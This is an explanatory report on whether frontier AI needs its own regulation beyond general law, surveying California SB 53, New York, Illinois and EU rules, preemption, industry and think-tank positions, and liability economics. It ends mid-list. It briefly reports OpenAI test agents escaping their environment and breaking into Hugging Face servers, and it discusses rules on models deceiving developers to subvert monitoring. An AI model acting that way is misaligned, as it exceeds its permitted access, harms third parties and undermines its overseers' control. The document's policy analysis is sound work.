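# Whether AI needs its own regulation beyond general law, and where frontier AI industry and advocacy groups stand

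## General law, AI-specific law and the groups in the dispute

The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs its own regulation concerns the most capable AI systems and the few companies that build them. One side argues that laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection, negligence, product liability and computer crime law, already cover most of the harm these systems can do. The other argues that these laws act too late or leave gaps, and that legislatures should impose specific duties on AI developers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split among people who write about general-purpose AI: some want entirely new laws and institutions, and others would rather adapt existing laws. Most of the developers and their lobbying are in the United States, where several states have passed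 statutes on the most advanced AI but Congress has not.

### One break-in under two kinds of law

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no employee had told them to. Which laws already apply to a case like this?

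The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on hacking, is the obvious law to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer. It makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and lets victims with large enough losses sue. Applying it to AI agents is difficult because it requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offenses, intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, considers several scenarios. If a user tells the agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user is in much the same position as any other hacker. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, a court would probably ask how foreseeable the break-in was. A company that deliberately avoided finding out what its agents were doing might count as "willfully blind", which courts can treat as knowledge. If neither the developer nor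 the operator could have anticipated the break-in, criminal intent becomes much harder to prove. As of July 2026, no court had decided a criminal case of this kind.

A plaintiff who sues for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, does not have to prove intent. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected most suits to be for negligence. The plaintiff would have to show that the laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. A state can also sue without waiting for the victim to do so. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its statute on nuisance, a doctrine that long predates computers.

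General law therefore applies to the case at several points, but an AI-specific law adds duties that apply whether or not anyone breaks into anything. The clearest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an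 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds, and it may not cover an agent that escapes from a test. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that copies some data and injures nobody falls outside the first three categories, and whether it fits the deception category is arguable. LawAI, a legal think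 tank, concluded that the state reporting laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. It added that even when those laws do require a report, the report need contain very little.

Statutes of this type also don't compensate anyone. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, lets only the state's attorney general sue, for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its duties add to those under other law and leave existing remedies intact, so a firm in Hugging Face's position would still need the hacking statute or a negligence claim to recover its losses. The dispute is over whether the added duties and penalties are worth having.

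### The terms of the argument

In this debate, general law means law that was not written for AI but still applies to it. AI-specific law imposes duties that apply because a product is an AI system or a company is an AI developer. A technology-neutral rule governs an activity or a harm regardless of the technology involved.

Most general law is technology-neutral, but a legislature can also write new laws that are technology-neutral. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, observed that Britain's computer crime statute dates from 1990, and asked whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm. Parliament could create that offense without using the words "artificial intelligence". Someone can therefore consistently think that the law has a gap and still oppose AI-specific law.

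Rules also differ in timing. Some, such as requirements to test, disclose or obtain a license, bind a company before any harm has happened, while others impose liability afterward. In this dispute, the general statutes mostly impose liability after harm and the AI-specific ones mostly impose duties before it, but there are exceptions both ways. California's complaint relies on general law but seeks an injunction, which would govern OpenAI's future conduct. California also has an AI-specific rule that applies only after harm has happened. According to Alston & Bird, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot escape civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

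The phrase "existing law" causes the most confusion. Opponents of new AI statutes usually mean general law by it, but a good deal of AI-specific law now exists. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The summary of SB 53 in Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) opens with "existing law generally regulates artificial intelligence", referring to an earlier statute that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Someone who says that existing law is enough may therefore want to keep SB 53 or to repeal it.

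### Model, use or company

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. That level changes every few months, so a statute needs a more fixed definition. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

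These definitions reflect a choice about whether a rule should apply to the model, to its use, or to the company that builds it.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is the standard American example of a rule attached to models. It covered models that passed the same 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Such a rule appeals because it burdens only a handful of developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they like. But it relies on training compute as a proxy for danger, which can fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in the month of the veto. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

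A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. Colorado's 2024 act on "high-risk" systems took this approach. Wang and colleagues prefer it for general-purpose AI because the same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and the risks have little in common. They argue that rules for the model as a whole end up broad but shallow. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that use-based rules can be just as onerous, because they impose compliance costs on every business that adopts AI and so discourage adoption. The break-in suggests that use-based rules also leave a gap, since a rule about hiring or lending doesn't cover damage a model does during the developer's own testing, before the model has any customers.

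The third approach is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would impose duties based on a feature of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing. They cite banking and insurance as precedents, where risky products change quickly and regulators supervise the firm. Such a rule could cover conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They would keep the other two approaches but give them less weight.

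Legislatures mix these. SB 53 applies only to developers with a model above the compute threshold, and its heavier duties apply only if the company is also above the revenue threshold. A very rich developer is therefore exempt if none of its models used enough compute. This could matter a good deal, because few models may have used that much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cited outside estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The estimates put about fifteen more between 10^25, where the European Union's stricter duties begin, and 10^26.

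### The frontier laws so far

Four AI-specific laws on frontier models are in force or about to be. Three are American and closely resemble each other. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois modeled its law on those two but went further by becoming the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

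| Law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and a copyright policy for general-purpose models (from 10^23 operations); evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity for the largest (from 10^25) | Enacted June 2024; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
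| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed July 2026; most provisions from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

CSIS found that the European law covers more models than any of the state laws, and a wider range of harms. Those harms include disruption of infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, while the state laws are limited to catastrophes.

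The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. A House bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dates from July 2026. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement in which companies may give the government access to their models before release.

### Preemption

Because the states moved first, much of the American argument concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. How much state law is displaced depends on the wording of the federal law. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If this were the single national rule, it would override New York's 72-hour deadline. Under floor preemption, which displaces only weaker state laws, New York would keep its deadline, and only states that allowed more than 15 days would lose theirs. The wording also affects whether general law still applies. A clause that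 displaces state statutes on AI development might still allow an ordinary negligence suit, while a clause about liability for harm from AI could block it.

The Trump administration wants a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The Illinois bill would similarly restrict cities by making the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago could not pass its own ordinance on the subject. California can avoid duplicate reporting rules without federal preemption. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least about as strict as SB 53's, and a developer that opts for that standard and meets it also satisfies California's reporting rule.

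### The groups

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI use it to work on safety practices and share information. Trade associations lobby for their member companies, which may buy AI as well as build it. Think tanks such as CSIS and LawAI publish research and proposals for legislators. Campaign groups press for particular laws. After the Hugging Face breach, Public Citizen urged Congress in Tech Policy Press to consider mandatory incident reporting and independent safety evaluations. Political action committees raise money and spend it on elections, including those of the legislators who write AI bills.

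The developers also lobby in their own names, sometimes for regulation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 and said the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

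## The case for relying on general law

Much of the technology industry, along with several think tanks that favor free markets, would rely mostly on general law to regulate AI. Three documents from late 2025 make this case at length. Two are replies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back. One reply came from TechNet (2025), a lobbying network of technology executives with more than 100 member companies, and the other from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organization that applies economics to legal policy. The third document is an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on what general law would still cover if Congress stopped the states from regulating AI.

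### How much new law the position allows

Under the strong version of this position, legislatures should create no new duties for AI. Under the gap-filling version, legislatures could pass a new law once someone has shown that existing law does not address a harm.

ICLE comes closest to the strong version of this case. It sees "no gap in legal authority" over discrimination by algorithms, and it argues that AI-specific rules could add hardly any safety beyond what general law already provides. *Congress Should Not Create AI-Specific Regulation, Say Techies* (Whipple, 2023) reports a similar argument made at a panel by Joshua Landau of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group. He urged Congress to write laws about harms instead of laws about AI, except for laws that settle who is liable when AI is involved.

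TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce hold the gap-filling version. At a conference summarized in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* (2025), the Chamber's technology lead, Jordan Crenshaw, favored using existing laws on fraud, discrimination and child protection where possible, and passing new ones for problems they don't cover, such as deepfakes. Cato is somewhere in between. It doubts that much new law is needed, but it would let states amend their general laws to make clear that they cover AI.

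All of these groups want Congress to act. ICLE asks for a federal statute that would stop states from regulating how companies design, train and test models. TechNet wants a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until a federal framework exists, and in March 2026 it called such a framework essential. The groups want to rely on existing general law rather than AI-specific law, and ICLE's proposal would probably displace much of SB 53.

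The White House takes a similar position. In its March 2026 framework, it asks Congress for legislation, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. But in a passage that PYMNTS quotes, it tells Congress to work through existing regulators and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

What would count as a gap? TechNet's October comment and its policy agenda of January 2026, TechNet's *Artificial Intelligence*, together amount to a test with four parts:

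1. The harm is known or "rationally anticipated".
2. Existing law demonstrably fails to cover it.
3. Clarification, enforcement guidance or better coordination between agencies would not solve the problem.
4. The new law is narrow enough to address only that gap.

A swindler might clone a grandson's voice and phone his grandmother for money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that federal wire-fraud law already seems to cover such scams, so this case fails the second part. Police may need more money and staff, but they don't need a new offense. If it is merely unclear how an existing rule applies to AI, the case fails the third part, because the agency can issue guidance. A deepfake that humiliates someone without defrauding anyone has a better chance of passing, if no existing offense fits it.

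The first part of TechNet's test includes harms that one can rationally anticipate, even if they have not happened yet, so the test does not by itself rule out a law against catastrophes. Much depends on what evidence a legislature accepts, which TechNet does not specify.

### Conduct that is already unlawful

The most basic argument is that general laws target a harm or a wrongdoer, whatever tool the wrongdoer uses. Cato notes that courts applied ordinary rules of professional conduct to sanction lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had invented. Cato also quotes Rohit Chopra, who said in 2023 as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

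ICLE draws its examples from federal enforcement. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle allegations that it had programmed its recruiting software to reject older applicants. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the complaint, had never tested whether the product could do legal work.

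These cases are good evidence that using AI is no defense, but weaker evidence that general law is enough, because in each one a company did something familiar and the authorities acted afterward. An applicant rejected by software may never learn enough to complain. The argument for general law is also weakest when nobody meant any harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the hacking statute awkwardly.

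### Targeting errors

ICLE's second argument is that a rule written specifically for AI is likely to make what economists call targeting errors, both restricting beneficial uses and missing actual harms. This is because AI is a general-purpose technology, used for factory quality control as well as for generating video, and nobody knows what most of its uses will be.

Crenshaw illustrated the first error with a hypothetical law that classes all AI in employment as high-risk because a biased algorithm can unfairly cost someone a job. That law would also cover the algorithm a ride-hailing app uses to assign work to drivers, and a ban there would force the company to have people dispatch every car by hand. An example of the second error is that SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small but capable model.

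General law is sometimes badly targeted too, and the same groups give examples. TechNet points out that federal trucking rules require someone to set out warning devices within ten minutes when a truck stops on the shoulder, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do it. ICLE objects that requiring pilots to have medical certificates makes no sense for software. Both rules were written for human operators, without any mention of AI.

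Cato acknowledges that relying on general law carries risks. It warns that agencies may interpret their rules overzealously and block valuable uses of AI along with harmful ones, and that general laws on privacy or young people's online safety may heavily burden AI even though they aren't about it. As a remedy, it proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator temporarily lifts certain requirements for participating companies, often with substitute conditions. The results help regulators judge whether the old rule is still worth having.

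ICLE proposes more than a sandbox. It wants Congress to define "driver" to include automated driving systems and to direct the road safety agency to set performance standards for them, on matters such as how they detect objects and how they respond to failures. Those standards would apply because the product is an automated system, so they would in effect be AI-specific rules. General laws can be badly targeted just as AI-specific ones can, and fixing them sometimes requires adding provisions about AI.

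### Waiting for evidence

ICLE calls its recommendation "strategic forbearance". The economic argument for it is based on option value, which is the value of being able to decide later. Suppose that a rule is hard to undo once it is in place, and that regulators will know much more in three years about which harms are real. A legislature that waits can then pass a better rule, instead of being stuck with the mistakes in an early one. Waiting is the better choice if the expected benefit of the better rule exceeds the expected harm in the meantime.

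ICLE cites a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued for holding back from development when its damage to the environment could not be undone. ICLE applies this reasoning to regulation, treating the rule as the irreversible step. Someone who thinks the technology could do irreversible harm can use the same reasoning to favor early rules. The argument for waiting therefore depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to reverse, which the theory doesn't settle.

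ICLE cites space tourism as a precedent. By its account, a 2004 statute barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies experimented, the agency collected flight data, and a large industry developed. This is a good example of patience but an odd example of relying on general law, because Congress wrote the statute for a single technology. The agency still had to license launches, and operators had to disclose the risks to passengers in writing and obtain their consent. A frontier AI law modeled on this statute would be stricter in one respect than SB 53, which requires no license.

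Colorado's act on high-risk AI suggests that mistaken statutes are less permanent than ICLE's theory requires. The governor signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original 2024 act was due to take effect, so the original never will (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to mounting concern about overregulation. Supporters of forbearance can fairly say that the legislature guessed wrong in 2024, but it corrected the error before the duties bound anyone.

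The argument also holds that courts and agencies refine general law case by case. This works only if the cases produce usable rules. TechNet says that the FTC's consent decrees on AI-based consumer scoring and facial recognition set important precedents but gave companies little guidance for the future. The iTutorGroup case also ended in a settlement, so no court had to decide how the statute applies to a hiring algorithm. In its January agenda, TechNet insists that policymakers avoid private rights of action, meaning rights for individuals to sue, mainly because it is concerned about abusive litigation. But fewer suits would give judges fewer chances to refine the law.

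The Cato Institute runs into the same difficulty over copyright. The White House framework would leave it to the courts to decide whether training a model on copyrighted works is "fair use", which requires no permission. Cato wants Congress to declare that it is fair use, because the uncertainty favors large laboratories that already hold data and makes entry harder for new firms. That worry is sensible, but it is a reason to pass a statute rather than wait for courts to decide cases.

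### Fixed costs and small firms

A company must pay for much of the same legal work to write a compliance program whether it has twenty employees or twenty thousand. ICLE infers that regulation acts as a barrier to entry and protects the largest developers from competition. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) similarly argues that small firms lack the scale to spread the fixed costs of state privacy laws. The burden grows when states pass different laws, because a company may have to meet several sets of definitions at once.

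The fixed-cost argument is sound as economics, but its strength depends on whom a law covers. Crenshaw suggested exempting small businesses from state rules, and the frontier statutes already do something similar. SB 53, for example, puts most of its duties on large developers, and a startup that builds a product on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer. The argument is therefore stronger against a law such as Colorado's original act, which applied to businesses that use AI in many sectors, than against a law that covers only a handful of rich companies.

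Complying with general law has fixed costs too. TechNet says that when companies, especially startups, can't tell how existing rules apply to AI, they delay products or do more than the law requires. Large firms can more easily afford a lawyer's opinion on an ambiguous statute. A clear AI-specific rule could in principle cost a small company less than a vague general one, although a clear general rule would cost even less.

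### Separate rules for people and machines

Landau objected that a legal distinction between what AI does and what humans do creates loopholes. If one method of causing a harm carries lighter duties than another, people who want to cause the harm, or who are merely careless, will choose that method. Landau thought this would also distort research and development.

New York City's hiring law shows how this might happen. As ICLE describes it, employers must have automated hiring tools audited for bias when the output is a substantial factor in their decisions. An employer needs no audit if it relies on its managers' instincts, even if the managers are more biased than the software, or if it can argue that the software's score was only a minor consideration.

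The loophole is serious when an AI-specific law replaces a general one, but it matters less when the new law adds a duty to existing law. A biased manager in New York is still subject to federal employment law, and the Illinois act on frontier models leaves existing remedies intact. Landau's exception for liability is also wider than it may appear, because it includes the question of who is liable for an agent that nobody instructed, which is among the hardest that frontier systems raise.

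### AI-assisted lending discrimination

Lending is a fair test of this position because the general statutes that cover it are old and detailed, and TechNet cites them as proof that AI-specific law would be redundant. Consider a hypothetical lender that approves loans using a model that is never given an applicant's race. The model does use the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, and as a result it denies Black and Hispanic applicants more often.

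The main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The CFPB implements it through a rule called Regulation B. Together they also require a lender that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explained that this duty is the same whatever technology the lender uses. A lender can't just tell an applicant that the score was too low, or excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the circular only interpreted the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

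Unintended bias is harder to address. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender can't justify it. Regulation B recognized this doctrine for decades, but on 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that effectively ended it under the credit act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms have sued, but they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027.

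The remaining protection against unintended bias depends on the type of loan and the state. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and that act covers loans secured by a home. It does not cover credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some small-business credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Victims of unintended bias in these kinds of lending must rely on state law, and some states, including New Jersey and Massachusetts, recognize disparate-impact claims. The housing department has also proposed to rescind its disparate-impact regulations, which would leave courts to decide claims over home loans without them, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

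State law can still be effective. The college default rate comes from a case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to set eligibility and terms. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, used the default rate as a variable, automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and sent inaccurate explanations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the variable and the automatic refusals, adopt written policies on its use of AI, and report regularly to the state. The attorney general obtained these terms without an AI statute. They resemble the preventive duties of an AI-specific law, but they bind only one company and came only after the alleged violations.

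The example supports relying on general law because the gap that opened in July is not specific to AI. It exists equally for a loan officer using a paper scorecard, and Congress could close it by adding disparate impact to the credit act without mentioning algorithms. But it also shows how much general law depends on who enforces it. TechNet cited the act in January 2026 as a reason further duties would be duplicative, and by July the part that dealt with unintended bias was gone.

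Under TechNet's test, a legislature looks for missing protections, but whether this is a "gap" depends on what one thinks the law should forbid. The CFPB says Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination, and on that view nothing is missing. Its critics see a gap that guidance can't fix, because the agency that would write the guidance made the change on purpose.

TechNet and ICLE would also loosen the duty to give reasons. TechNet considers the explanations that Regulation B requires incompatible with machine learning and wants guidance on what will suffice. ICLE would amend the act so that lenders could meet the duty with explanations that satisfy set documentation and testing standards, even if nobody can fully interpret the model. They may be right that some accurate models are hard to explain, but they are asking to change a general law because of AI while citing the same law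 as evidence that general law works.

### A model with no fixed use

The lending statutes work as well as they do because each case involves a creditor, an applicant, a decision and a regulator that knows the business. A developer that trains a general-purpose model is usually not the creditor, the applicant or a company the regulator oversees. If a bank uses the model to refuse loans, the credit act's duties fall on the bank. If the model can also find security flaws or help with biology, no single agency covers all of these uses, so the White House's preference for existing sector regulators leaves the developer with no obvious supervisor.

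ICLE praises general statutes for judging outcomes, such as whether a company deceived a consumer, rather than the process that led to them. But a frontier model may have no such outcomes for months while its developer tests it internally, which leaves only the process to judge. ICLE asserts, without citing anything, that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety". Yet for medical software, it recommends that the government approve a manufacturer's systems for testing and monitoring, so that a product can keep changing without fresh approval each time. It is hard to see why such checks would be informative for a diagnostic program that changes every month but not for a frontier model.

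Government may also stretch a general law when it has no better option. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, because it was worried about the hacking abilities of the company's most advanced models. LawAI wrote that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. It called this a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress should legislate for the national security risks of frontier systems. The order is also an example of the over-application that Cato warned about.

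Advocates of general law can reply that the fault lay with the officials, not the lack of an AI statute. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, argued in the Washington Examiner that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules before people understand the technology's benefits, and that the government can still act. Londono added that an administration that panics at every advance has no real policy. That criticism is reasonable, but officials who fear a model and have no procedure for judging it are likely to use whatever power they have.

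Preemption could also weaken the general law that is supposed to make AI-specific rules unnecessary. ICLE wants Congress to displace state rules on AI development, including implicit ones, but to preserve ordinary tort law. Its template is the Airline Deregulation Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted broadly enough to stop indirect regulation. A negligence suit that blames a laboratory for careless testing is a claim about how it develops models, so a court might find that a clause modeled on the airline act blocks the suit.

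## The case for rules written for frontier AI

Someone can want special rules for frontier developers and still think general law handles most misuse of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are illegal with or without AI. They want new law for a narrower set of risks, such as a model that deceives its developer during training or helps someone make a biological weapon.

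There are four arguments for rules written for frontier AI. First, regulators cannot see what developers know about their models. Second, some harms would cost more than any developer could pay. Third, some harms cannot be undone. Fourth, a general-purpose model has no single use that a use-based rule could govern. These arguments support different rules, and a person who accepts only the first has little reason to support a licensing agency.

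### What developers know

A developer learns what its model can do by training and testing it, often well before anyone outside the company has access. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, if they emerge at all, which is also when they are hardest to measure. For now, the public depends on the large developers for much of its understanding of the risks. This is a problem for TechNet's requirement that a harm be known or rationally anticipated, because much of the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that the law would bind.

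California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three research leaders for advice on this problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any bill. It finds "systemic opacity" in the industry. Outsiders know too little about how developers acquire data, keep their models secure, test them before release and track their effects afterward.

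Their remedy is "trust but verify". They draw on the history of consumer products and energy, where they see the value of using an industry's expertise while independently verifying its safety claims. Developers would publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers set, and others could check it. Employees who report problems and outside researchers who test the models would have legal protection. A reporting system would collect reports of harms that occur after release.

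They also answer ICLE's argument for waiting. In their view, evidence includes modeling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, as well as harm that has already happened. They recommend "evidence-generating" policies, meaning rules that mainly produce better information for later decisions. Legislators who wait may not learn much if developers can keep their test results private.

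The best objection is that general law already provides ways to get information, since plaintiffs can demand documents once they have sued and agencies can issue subpoenas. But plaintiffs and agencies usually act because they suspect something has gone wrong, and they may have no grounds for suspicion when the problem is inside a laboratory. The objection does limit how much new law the argument can justify. Bommasani and colleagues say that existing agencies may be able to act on what incident reports reveal, without any new power over AI. On that view, a fairly limited AI-specific law would make the facts available, and general law would govern much of the response.

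A duty to report bad news can also discourage a company from looking for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, a developer could avoid it by not testing for those properties. The rules they propose would apply whatever the tests showed, and would require developers to disclose regularly what they found and how they tested, so a developer that ran no tests would have to say so.

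### Harm beyond a company's means

Liability deters carelessness by making a company pay for the harm it causes. This works less well when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, because a bankrupt company loses no more if the damage doubles. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

A hypothetical developer is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance.

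| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0.1% | 0.05% | |
| Society's expected loss | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's expected loss | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Society would gain a net $300 million each year if the developer bought the safeguard, but the developer would be $175 million worse off. The developer therefore has a financial reason to refuse, even if it knows the exact odds and the courts never make a mistake.

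The result depends heavily on how much the company is worth. A developer worth $400 billion would break even on the safeguard, while one worth more than $1 trillion would risk bearing the whole loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether real developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, about the most that insurers could feasibly cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have been scared off. Trout had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't.

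Those finances date from 2025, and $20 billion is one-fiftieth of the harm in the example. Inability to pay may therefore be a minor problem for a large accident but a serious one for a catastrophe. In theory, a company with limited assets also gets its precautions at a slight discount, because money spent on safety would otherwise go to victims in a bankruptcy. The discount is too small to matter here, since at a 0.05% chance of disaster it comes to $100,000 on a $200 million safeguard.

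A stronger objection is that the calculation leaves out most of what executives care about. They want their companies to survive, and presumably don't want to kill anyone. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, so their decisions may not depend much on their companies' finances.

But several other pressures Trout identifies also lead to too little care. Developers are racing for market share. Competitors can benefit from one company's safety research without paying for it. A disaster at one laboratory would damage the reputation of all of them, yet each bears the full cost of its own precautions. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. These pressures affect developers that could pay a judgment as well as those that couldn't, so the case for outside rules doesn't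 depend entirely on the risk of bankruptcy.

### Near misses and compulsory insurance

Someone who prefers liability to regulation might try to fix it by, for example, adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for near misses, which are small accidents that could have been catastrophes. The developer in the example does not pay for $950 million of the $1 billion yearly loss it imposes on everyone. Suppose the same carelessness also causes a near miss about once every ten years. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion each time would make up the difference, and a company worth $50 billion could pay them. If the safeguard also halved the near misses, it would save the developer $500 million a year, so the developer would buy it.

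This works only if near misses are common enough. If they occurred less than about twice a century, the necessary award would exceed the value of the company and the original problem would return. A court would also have to estimate the odds and cost of a disaster that never happened, using evidence held mostly by the developer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages above about nine times compensatory damages. A near miss that did $50 million of damage would rarely support punitive damages above $450 million, about a twentieth of what the example requires. A near miss inside a laboratory might never reach a court unless the developer had to report it.

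Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay a yearly premium against a remote loss. If an insurer covered the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion before profit and expenses, and the safeguard would cut it by $500 million. But nobody sells such a policy. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus (roughly, capital beyond their liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion. If the developer had a more realistic $20 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, the safeguard would save it $35 million, still far less than the safeguard costs.

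Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or insist on particular precautions, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication. But insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Trout's review of the evidence finds that the net effect depends on the type of risk. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

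The most encouraging precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's nuclear plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Several conditions help an insurer work like this:

- It covers a few large companies, so detailed inspections are worth the expense.
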